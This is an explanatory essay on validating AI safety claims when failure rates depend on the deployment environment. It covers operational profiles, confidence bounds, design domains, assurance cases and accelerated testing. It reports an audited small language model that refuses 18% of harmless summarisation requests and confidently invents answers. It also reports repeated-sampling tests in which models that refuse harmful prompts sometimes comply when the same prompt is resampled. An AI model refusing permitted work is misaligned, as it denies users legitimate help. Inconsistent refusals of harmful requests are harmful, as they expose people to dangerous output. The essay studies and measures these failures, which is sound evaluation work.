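# Validating AI safety claims when failure rates depend on the deployment environment

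## What a failure rate is and why it changes with the environment

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is usually a claim about how often the system fails. A carmaker may claim that its driverless cars crash less than once in a given number of miles, a hospital may claim that its image-reading program misses few cancers, and a software company may claim that its chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice. Validating such a claim means gathering evidence about failures and judging whether there is enough of it. Reliability engineers have done this for decades with telephone switches, aircraft parts and ordinary software, and people who assess AI have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

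AI systems make validation harder because their failures depend heavily on the deployment environment. This environment includes everything outside the system that affects how often it fails, such as inputs, users, connected tools, weather, location, and equipment. For example, a car can drive well on dry streets for a year and then stall on a flooded one. A failure rate given as a single number leaves out where it was measured and on what mix of work.

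### Counting failures

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated safety requirement, as judged by a stated procedure. The procedure matters a lot for chatbots, because a person or another model has to decide whether an answer was harmful, and a stricter grader will find more failures in the same transcripts. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) counts a failure whenever the outputs of a run do not meet its requirements, including when they come too late. Engineers distinguish a failure from a fault, which is its underlying cause, as *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) does. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure until some input triggers it.

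A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of use over which the failures are counted. Six failures in two million miles, for example, is a rate of 3 per million miles. The rate applies to a named version of the system in named conditions. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring exposure in miles driven for autonomous vehicles and in number of calls for an algorithm inside a larger product. For other systems, exposure can be the number of patients or conversations.

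The choice of unit can make the same events look common or rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that about 0.01% of messages did. These are not failure rates, because a user's distress is not an error by the chatbot. But failures per user and failures per message can differ in the same way, so anyone comparing two systems has to check that the units match.

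### How the mix of conditions sets the overall rate

A stratum is a class of conditions, such as fog or long chatbot sessions with tool use, in which the failure rate is roughly constant. The operational profile is the share of exposure in each stratum. The profile should also cover rare conditions. The US National Academies ask software testers to describe infrequent and exceptional uses as well as typical ones.

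The overall failure rate follows from the profile by simple bookkeeping. Suppose a system runs for T hours in total. Stratum 1 takes a share p₁ of that time, so the system spends p₁T hours in it, and if it fails there at a rate of λ₁ per hour it will produce about λ₁p₁T failures. Add up the failures from all the strata, divide by T, and the total time cancels:

overall rate = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₖλₖ

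A system might fail once per million hours in clear air and 50 times per million hours in fog. Fog might make up 1% of its operating hours at first, then 5% after winter comes or the operator moves it to a foggier coast.

| Condition | Failures per million hours in that condition | Share of use, before | Adds to overall rate | Share of use, after | Adds to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
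| Clear air | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Fog | 50 | 1% | 0.50 | 5% | 2.50 |
| All use | | 100% | 1.49 | 100% | 3.45 |

The overall rate has more than doubled, although the system is the same. Fog caused a third of the failures before the change and nearly three quarters after it. Eliminating every failure in clear air would now lower the overall rate only from 3.45 to 2.50.

Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell why the overall rate rose to 3.45. It would also have reached 3.45 if fog had stayed at 1% of use and the failure rate in fog had risen from 50 to 246 per million hours, which would be a much more worrying finding about the system. Musa and Ackerman's simplest model, in which expected failures are proportional to running time, holds only while both the software and its operational profile stay the same.

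### Why a rate moves

In the fog example, the failure rate changes because the mix of conditions changes. Machine learning is especially prone to this. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that statistical learning tends to achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, so errors rise when those cases become common. In November 2026, several Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during heavy rain, and the company halted service for a day, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A week of storms raises the share of driving on wet and flooded streets, which would raise the overall rate of stalling even if the cars handled each flooded street as well as before. For a chatbot, the mix may shift towards long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context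 in sensitive conversations* (2026) treats these as a separate problem, because a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

In medicine, the mix can change when a clinic buys new machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of Google's AI on British mammograms. The AI recommended recalling 10.9% of the women for further checks when the images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner, and 6.3% when they came from an older model. Most women whom such a program flags do not have cancer, so the gap consists largely of false alarms. By the formula, a clinic that takes half its images on each model should expect a recall rate of 8.6%, rising to 10.9% once it has replaced all its old scanners. This assumes that the scanner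 explains the gap, but the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. The images dated from 2015 and 2016, and two thirds of them came from the older model. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 British machines in 2023 and early 2024 and found none of that model.

The failure rate can also change within a condition while the mix of conditions stays the same. Mackenzie and colleagues mention a case in which an upgrade to a scanner's image processing made an AI recall several times as many women, although people could hardly see the difference in the images. Someone who had defined the stratum as "this model of scanner" would have seen no change in the profile. An update to a language model can also lower the rate. OpenAI estimated that a new version of its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses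 in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Strictly, an updated model is a new system version with its own failure rate, so evidence about the old version applies to it only with an argument for why it should.

Waymo encountered a subtler case in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. This had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. A delayed response at a dark signal was more likely when thousands of other signals were dark too. An analyst could split the stratum into isolated dark signals and city-wide outages, and the same event would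 then count as a change of mix. So the line between the two causes depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the strata, and a rate that jumps inside a stratum is often a sign that the stratum was too coarse.

A condition that nobody has seen before is worse, because the formula has no term for it. Its share and failure rate are both unknown, and reweighting old results can't supply them. The National Academies give new kinds of vehicle and new diseases as examples, and point out that a system can encounter them without leaving its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed and permitted to operate. For language models, working alone for very long stretches was a new condition of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not captured and that appeared during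 limited internal use of such a model. Length was part of the cause, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs.

### What a clean record is worth

So far we have treated the rates as known, but a tester can run only a limited number of trials, and a low count of failures may be luck. A cautious tester therefore reports an upper confidence bound, which is calculated from the data by a method whose results rarely fall below the true failure rate, for example only 5% of the time. The 5% is how often the method gives too low a bound over many uses, not the probability that this particular system is unsafe. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, a program under repair had failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time. Their best estimate of its current rate was 0.85 failures per hour, and their 95% upper bound was 1.47.

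Often the tester has seen no failures at all. The obvious estimate is then zero, which nobody should believe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain a rule that the statistician Hanley had published for this situation. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

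(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. The approximation is good for n above 30 and tolerable below that. For 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact value is 14%. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim of at most 3 failures per thousand. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/T after T failure-free hours or miles. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3.

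Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which surgeons had reported no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. The results were compatible with true risks as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. About 25 operations without an injury give a bound of 12 in 100.

The rule depends on two assumptions that AI testing can easily violate. One is that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester collects 3,000 conversations without a failure, but from only 30 people, who each asked much the same thing a hundred times. If each person's conversations succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%. The assumption failed differently in the case of Waymo's dark signals. Because the signals were handled through a shared queue, a clean record on isolated signals could not support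 a bound for thousands at once.

The other assumption is that conditions stay constant, both during the trials and afterwards. Suppose the system from the fog example has run for two million hours without a failure, 1% of them in fog. The bound on its overall failure rate is then 1.5 per million hours, but the bound for fog alone, based on only 20,000 hours, is 3/20,000, or 150 per million hours. If fog now rises to 5% of use, the overall bound of 1.5 no longer holds. In the worst case consistent with the record, all the risk is in fog, so the bound for the new mix is 5% of 150, or 7.5 per million hours, which is five times the original bound even though the system has never failed.

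### Tests and field data

Evidence about failure rates comes from accelerated tests and from field data. An accelerated test makes failures appear sooner than ordinary use would, through more repetition, harsher conditions or selected cases, much like accelerated life testing of hardware. Without acceleration, a single machine would have to run for about 340 years without failure to support a claim of one failure per million hours. Testers control the conditions, so they can measure the rate in fog directly, before anyone is at risk. But the result is a rate under test conditions, and a test can't cover conditions its designers never thought of. Musa and Ackerman expected a test that draws its cases at random from the operational profile to match the rate in the field, but testers usually cut out repetitive cases to save time, and in their example this doubled the measured rate. The size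 of the correction, called the acceleration factor, has to come from outside the test. OpenAI's tests of long, high-risk conversations have the same limit. Safe-response performance improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, which is good evidence about those cases but doesn't show how many fewer unsafe answers users will receive.

Field data are failures and exposure recorded during real deployment. They reflect the real mix of conditions, including conditions nobody anticipated. But they become available only after people have been exposed to the system, and they describe only the version and mix of conditions in that period. Unreported failures make the rate look too low. Without a record of exposure, no rate can be computed, which is why Musa and Ackerman proposed building usage meters into software. Differences between places, such as in crash rates by city, can come from roads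 or weather rather than the system. Data on rare conditions also accumulate slowly. If 1% of operating hours are in fog, the system above would need two million hours in the field to produce, on average, one failure in fog. A tester could run it in fog for every hour of a trial, but only field data can show whether the tester's fog resembles the city's.

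## Writing the claim: conditions, target rate and confidence

Nobody can test the statement "the system is safe", because no particular observation would contradict it. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) address this problem in the top-level claim of their safety argument for robots that use machine learning. They call "acceptably safe" abstract and vague, and replace it with the claim that the robot meets a list of safety requirements. Someone then has to show that a robot that meets every requirement is safe enough.

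### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot in its app and claims that it is safe for customers with questions about medicines. The chain's pharmacists first decide to count as a safety failure any answer that recommends more than the maximum dose in the official leaflet or overlooks an interaction listed there, as judged by two pharmacists who read the transcript. A wrong opening time does not count. Dong and colleagues draw a similar distinction for a program that reads traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is a safety failure but mistaking green for red is only a performance problem.

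Next come a unit and a number: fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000 contains such an answer. Adding a confidence level of 95% fixes the size of the test. By the rule of three, the chain needs 30,000 independent conversations without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure turns up. The chain then lists the parts of the system, the permitted conditions and the date on which the claim lapses:

> Version 4.2 of the assistant makes a dosing or interaction error, as judged by two pharmacists, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations (95% upper confidence bound). This applies with the March instructions, the leaflet search and the output filter switched on. It covers English conversations of up to 20 messages with adults asking about non-prescription medicines, in the mix of topics recorded in the spring pilot. The claim expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the version, instructions, search or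 filter changes, or if conversations of more than ten messages make up more than a tenth of use.

The claim has an expiry date because customers change even when the software doesn't. The clause about changed parts is needed because many applications run on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The chain therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version, or a way to detect when it has changed.

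### The configuration that people receive

The configuration a developer tests can differ from the one customers receive. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audits the small language model that Apple lets outside developers build into apps. Apple's technical report gives results for the model with a private adapter, an add-on trained for a particular task such as summarizing. The public interface doesn't give outside developers access to the adapter, so they ship the base model.

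One overall failure rate for the base model would mean very little, because its failures depend heavily on the task. The auditors asked it 110 questions built on false premises, for example about things that do not exist. It gave a confident made-up answer to 69% of them, against 7% to 26% for three other small models. It declined to answer less than 1% of 150 ordinary control questions, but it refused to summarize 18% of 310 harmless texts, while the other models refused none. The summaries it did write were more faithful than those of the other three models.

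Pandey and colleagues could not test the adapter, so their audit does not show how large the gap between the two configurations is. They do not dispute Apple's figures. They did not log the model's build or the operating system version, so their own rates cannot be tied to an exact version, and an update may already have changed them.

The configuration also includes the software around the model. The auditors wrote a wrapper that asked each question five times and withheld the answer when the responses disagreed too much. This cut confident made-up answers from 75% to 3% on 76 held-out false-premise questions, but on ordinary factual questions the wrapper let an answer through only 28% of the time. A developer who adds the wrapper needs a new claim, and probably a second target for unanswered questions.

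### Specifying the operational design domain

The pharmacy's list of conditions is a simple operational design domain. Engineers developed the idea for driverless cars and have since applied it to aviation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides such a domain into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. A car's speed belongs to the taxonomy, and the tightest turn it can make at each speed belongs to the ontology. Writers easily neglect the ontology. Without it, a domain that allows speeds up to 60 km/h and rain up to 10 mm an hour also allows both at once, even if the developer only tested them separately.

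Experts usually define the domain early in development, when many of these interactions are still unknown. Christensen and colleagues propose building it from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation becomes the centre of a small region, and a new situation gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises as it comes closer to recorded ones. The new situation counts as inside the domain if its score passes a threshold. Situations known to lie outside the domain shrink the regions near them. This method is meant to avoid including combinations that nobody recorded, which a simple outline around all the data could do. People must still decide which recordings show acceptable operation.

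In this method, a situation recorded a thousand times affects the domain's boundary no more than one recorded once. This is appropriate because the domain only defines whether fog, for example, is allowed, while the operational profile describes how much fog to expect.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending operational design domains to general AI models. Khlaaf argues that without such a domain, a model that people can use for almost anything has too many risks to assess. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and have no procedure for vehicles in general. Khlaaf would likewise require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Her taxonomy has five headings: the application, the people involved, the "vector" or part of the system through which harm can arise, protected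 characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. For the pharmacy, these headings would add pregnant customers and stored health data to the claim above. But the headings are categories, and a tester also needs measurable limits, such as the length of a conversation or the number of tools a model may use.

For AI agents, permission matters as well as ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours under hospital policy. Once the robot leaves its domain, all guarantees that depended on that domain no longer apply.

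Writing down a limit does not enforce it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models assigned a specific purpose would refuse requests outside it, and found all the models it tested unreliable. Some customers will ask the pharmacy's chatbot about prescription medicines. If the chain drops those conversations from the count, it may drop the most dangerous ones. It would do better to count any answer to such a question as a failure, and leave blocking the questions to the system's run-time controls.

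### Measuring the operational profile before launch

Dong and colleagues define the failure rate of an image classifier through the profile. If Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and I(x) is 1 when the system fails on x and 0 when it doesn't, then

λ = sum over all inputs x of Op(x) · I(x)

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. Grouping similar inputs into strata gives the formula for the overall rate from the previous section.

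Khlaaf objects that hardware parts wear out at random whereas software fails systematically, so measuring software's safety through random failures is a mistake. This definition also helps answer that objection, because the randomness in the formula comes from the inputs the system receives, and the system itself can be deterministic. Her point still limits the usefulness of a failure rate, which doesn't reveal the design flaw behind the failures and is only as good as the estimate of Op.

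Before launch, the developer has to combine several sources to make that estimate. Logs from a predecessor record a large amount of real use, but people use a new product differently. For example, customers who learn that a chatbot can read photographs will start sending them. A pilot captures the new behaviour, though usually from a small group of volunteers. If 20 of 2,000 pilot conversations concern children's doses, the best estimate of that share is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%. By the rule of three, a topic that never came up in the pilot could still make up 0.15% of use. Surveys can reach people whom the logs and the pilot miss, but they rely on what people say they will do.

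For vehicles, weather and traffic records go back years, but they need to be matched to the hours of operation. Suppose a city has fog in 10% of the hours between 6 and 10 in the morning and in 1% of all other hours, which averages 2.5% over the whole day. A shuttle service that does half its driving in those morning hours will spend 5.5% of its time in fog. With the failure rates from the earlier fog example, each extra percentage point of fog adds 0.49 failures per million hours, so using the city-wide figure would understate the overall rate by about 1.5 failures per million hours.

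How finely to divide the profile depends on how much testing the developer can do. The pharmacy chain's 30,000 clean conversations give a bound of 1 in 10,000 for all use together. Split evenly, they give 1 in 1,000 for each of 10 strata, or 1 in 100 for each of 100 strata. With ten separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%. The chain can keep that chance below 5% by calculating each bound at 99.5% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3.

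Coarse strata, by contrast, can hide large differences in failure rates. If 36 of the 40 failures in a "rain" stratum happened in the heaviest tenth of the rain, the average for rain overstates the failure rate in drizzle and understates it in downpours. A reasonable compromise is to split a stratum only where engineers expect very different failure rates, where the mix of conditions is likely to shift after launch, or where different people would be harmed. The National Academies suggest starting from a catalogue of scenarios that covers the entire domain and having separate teams draw up requirements independently. If the teams disagree, the strata probably need more work.

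### Choosing the target rate

An absolute target, such as one dangerous failure per million hours, is the easiest to test, but the number is hard to justify. Dong and colleagues start with a tolerable risk for the whole system and work down to its parts with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine. Suppose an accident happens only if a camera program and a backup sensor both miss an obstacle, and the backup misses once in 100 times. The camera program can then fail 100 times per million hours without breaking the target of one, provided that the two fail independently, which they may well not do in fog. The number can also come from the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, under which a new system should not noticeably raise the risk of death for the group with the lowest natural death rate.

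A target can also be relative. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators require many medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Driverless cars are compared with human drivers, so the target has to specify which drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes the "careful and competent" driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft UN regulation on automated driving set the same standard, and the UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

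The UK government decided against a numerical safety target for self-driving cars. It argues that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, and that crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorize a vehicle. Safety also varies between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Assessors would instead look at how a car behaves, such as how it anticipates hazards and treats other road users. The government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible, but self-driving cars make mistakes that people don't, and only crash data can show whether the government is right. British law does require ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year.

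Under the third approach, which British regulators call "as low as reasonably practicable", a developer keeps reducing risk until further reductions would take unreasonable cost or effort. This guards against a developer who meets a lenient target and stops. But it sets no failure rate to test against, and a dangerous system could satisfy it because nobody knows an affordable remedy. A testable claim would therefore also need a maximum failure rate and a list of the measures the developer considered and rejected.

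### On average or in every stratum

All three kinds of target leave open whether they apply to the overall rate or to each stratum. The invented figures below show injuries per 100 million miles.

| Conditions | Human drivers | Driverless system |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 | 20 |
| Night | 120 | 200 |
| Overall, with 20% of miles at night | 72 | 56 |
| Overall, with 40% of miles at night | 84 | 92 |

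When a fifth of its miles are at night, the system beats human drivers by 22% overall. But people on the road at night, including many shift workers, face 67% more risk than before, and people who travel by day get all of the benefit. The overall advantage disappears once night driving passes a third of total miles, even though neither the system nor the human drivers have got worse. If the system matched human drivers both by day and by night, no change in the mix of day and night driving could make it worse than them overall.

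An absolute target met only on average has the same defect, because a low rate in common conditions can offset a high one in rare conditions. Reducing risk as far as practicable can also favour the majority, though less obviously. A million-pound repair that prevents ten injuries a year in ordinary traffic looks worthwhile, but one that costs the same and prevents one injury every ten years among wheelchair users may not.

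The National Academies conclude that machine-learning components should maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout their domain, with much lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm. Under the UK government's less strict draft, self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". A developer who can't gather full evidence for every stratum could combine an average target with a ceiling for each stratum, such as one and a half times the human rate. The system in the table would exceed that ceiling at night.

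### How much exposure a target demands

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves by driving alone. American roads had seen 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The reasoning is that of the rule of three. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is

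n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years with no deaths. At a confidence level of 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the formula gives 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives 422 million. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, 4 million miles are enough at 95%. Measuring a death rate as low as the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths.

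The test is also hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths, on average, in 275 million miles, so they would have only a 5% chance of causing none and passing. Cars ten times as safe would pass about three times in four. If the target must hold in a stratum that makes up 1% of driving, collecting 275 million miles there would require 27.5 billion miles of ordinary driving.

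The method was not new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the work cites neither of two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. In the same exchange, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the work dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. It assumes, for instance, that the risk per mile stays constant, while a real fleet changes its software and routes. Fleets have also grown, and the UK government cites 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars up to January 2025. But human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause only 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths would have been weak evidence about fatal crashes. Claims about rare and severe failures therefore need other evidence, such as accelerated tests or the rates of milder failures.

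### Building an assurance case

An assurance case, or safety case when it concerns safety, is a written argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it. Lee and colleagues describe three parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence consists of artefacts such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Authors usually break the main claim into smaller ones until each can rest directly on evidence. The pharmacy's case might look like this:

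| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The counted errors include the serious harms | Pharmacists' analysis of hazards | A customer comes to harm in a way that nobody listed |
| Customers receive the configuration that the chain tested | Version records from the test and from the app | An unannounced model update |
| The test conversations match real use | Pilot records | A new feature attracts different questions |
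| The two pharmacists notice the errors | A trial with errors planted in transcripts | They miss a substantial share |
| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 conversations without a failure | Repeated or related conversations |

The transcripts directly support only the last row, and a case like this is most likely to fail on the others. A case that cited Apple's published results as evidence about an app built on the base model would fail on the second row. The UN regulation requires carmakers to submit a safety case, and its companion draft for countries such as the United States also requires them to describe the operational design domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that draft ties the safety case to monitoring after launch, so that manufacturers revise their list of hazards when incidents occur.

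A weakness in one row can change the number in another. If the trial with planted errors shows that the two pharmacists catch only 80% of them, then 30,000 conversations without a detected failure support a bound of 1.25 in 10,000, which misses the chain's target. To meet it, the chain would need 37,500 conversations without a detected failure, or reviewers who catch more errors.

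## Running accelerated tests in the laboratory

Few developers can wait for the millions of failure-free hours that a strict target requires, and hardware engineers have the same problem. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of satellite parts that must last 10 or 15 years but that the builder may have only eight months to test. Engineers therefore make failures happen sooner, which also makes their estimates more precise. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, notes that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do.

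### Ageing a chip in an oven

The simplest method is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, 14 times the normal use, it lasts about ten months if the faster pace doesn't change how many loads it survives.

A chip that already runs all day needs another method, so engineers heat it. Many chips fail because of slow chemical changes, and heat speeds these up. The Arrhenius equation, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius found from observations in the late 1800s, gives the speed of a simple reaction:

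R = γ · exp(−E / kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, or 1/11,605 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need before they react, and γ is a constant for the material. Suppose the chip fails once the reaction has done a fixed amount of damage. If the reaction runs twice as fast, the chip fails in half the time, so the acceleration factor is the reaction rate in the test divided by the rate in use. The constant γ cancels:

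acceleration factor = exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that runs at 55°C (328.15 K) in use and at 125°C (398.15 K) in the test has a factor of

exp[0.7 × 11,605 × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15)] = exp(4.352) ≈ 78

*Details of Reliability Calculations*, a page from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists an acceleration factor of 77 for the same values. With a factor of 78, a thousand hours in the oven stand for about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. If 1,000 chips all survive the thousand hours in the oven, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per million hours at 125°C. Dividing by 78 gives a bound of 0.04 per million hours at 55°C, assuming that the failure rate stays constant as the chips age.

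The bound is very sensitive to the activation energy. At 0.5 eV the acceleration factor is only 22, so the same test supports a bound of 0.13 per million hours. The sensitivity is greater over a wider temperature range. Between 25°C and 125°C, NIST calculates a factor of 133 for 0.5 eV and 17,597 for 1 eV.

### Tests that find weaknesses but give no rate

Engineers also run much harsher tests, called highly accelerated life tests. They shake a prototype, alternately heat and cool it, and keep raising the stress until something breaks. Then they look for the cause, and if they decide the same failure could happen in ordinary use, they change the design.

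Such a test produces a list of weaknesses but can't estimate the failure rate in the field, because no known law relates this mixture of stresses to ordinary use and the engineers have changed the product by the end of the test. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list predicting a product's life from such a test as a common pitfall. Engineers must also judge which of the weaknesses matter in ordinary use. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly effort to remove a failure that only the extreme stress had caused and that would never have occurred in use.

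### What makes an acceleration factor trustworthy

The factor of 78 holds only if the oven causes the same failures that occur at 55°C, but sooner, and a known law links their rate to temperature. For chips, the law comes from chemistry and long experience with similar parts. Even so, 78 is ambitious. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability specialist Evans, who considered factors of 10 reasonable and thought much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination".

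The conditions can fail in several ways. Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, blame the extrapolation that every such test requires. One common mistake is to apply a single factor to several kinds of failure. The figures below are invented, but they follow the Arrhenius equation:

| Kind of failure | Activation energy | Failures per million hours at 125°C | Acceleration factor | Failures per million hours at 55°C |
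|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded contact | 0.7 eV | 90 | 78 | 1.2 |
| Leaking seal | 0.3 eV | 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | | 100 | | 2.7 |

An engineer who divides all 100 failures by 78 will predict 1.3 failures per million hours, less than half the true rate. The leaking seal causes a tenth of the failures in the oven but more than half in use. NIST therefore recommends separating failures by kind before any calculation.

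Too much stress can also create new kinds of failure. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which a new kind of failure appeared only at the harshest setting. Engineers at first included the results from that setting, and their model produced physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use. Running a product more often or faster than normal can also give misleading results. A toaster that never cools between slices may wear out after fewer slices. Some copier parts last for more copies when the machine runs fast.

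The choice of curve matters even when the failures are all of one kind. Escobar and Meeker estimated how many cycles it would take for 10% of a new type of spring to fail. One plausible curve gave 900 million cycles and another gave 84 million. The test data favoured the first but couldn't rule out the second, because the curves differed mainly at mild stresses, where there was little or no data.

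These errors can be expensive. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes how General Electric stopped accelerated tests of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without a failure. The first compressor failed in the field after a year and a half, when customers were buying them in large numbers, and replacing them cost more than $450 million. An accelerated test of a new AT&T battery, designed in 1972, led to a predicted life of 70 years, but problems started in 1978.

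Even a correct acceleration factor only converts results from one controlled condition to another. Escobar and Hong (2008) point out in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability* that customers use products in much more varied ways than laboratories do.

### Sending the same prompt a hundred times

People who test AI systems have borrowed the idea of acceleration, and sometimes its vocabulary. The simplest way to apply it is to give a model the same input many times. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply the next time.

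Broadwater (2026) based a test on this in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The test uses 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud, weapons and privacy violations. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, all well behind the best models of late 2026, and varied their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, although small numerical differences in the hardware can still change the result.

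Each model first took a shallow test, answering each prompt three times at temperature 0, much as in ordinary benchmarks. Each model then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers. Answers counted as failures if they were harmful, incoherent, or evasive, meaning that they didn't clearly refuse a harmful request. In the shallow test, an evasive answer earned half a point and a safe one a full point.

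All four models had some failures at every temperature, although their shallow scores ran from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. The contrast was sharpest for two models that had scored almost the same:

| Result at temperature 0 | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow score, 3 answers per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful answers, 100 per prompt | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful or evasive | 19.5% | 1.7% |
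| Harmful, evasive or incoherent | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under the broadest definition of failure, and 11 times as often when incoherent answers weren't counted as failures. The definition affected the comparison more than any of the temperatures did.

Repetition alone can't explain the gap in the table, although Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide differences that repetition reveals. An average over three answers per prompt estimates the same quantity as an average over 100, only less precisely. Under the shallow test's scoring rule, Gemma's 100 answers per prompt give a score of 0.88 and GPT-OSS's give 0.92, well below the reported 0.978 and 0.989. With 270 answers in the shallow test, chance would rarely move Gemma's score by more than 0.03. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging. The records aren't enough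 to determine what it was, partly because a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), gives about 225 prompts for what looks like the same comparison.

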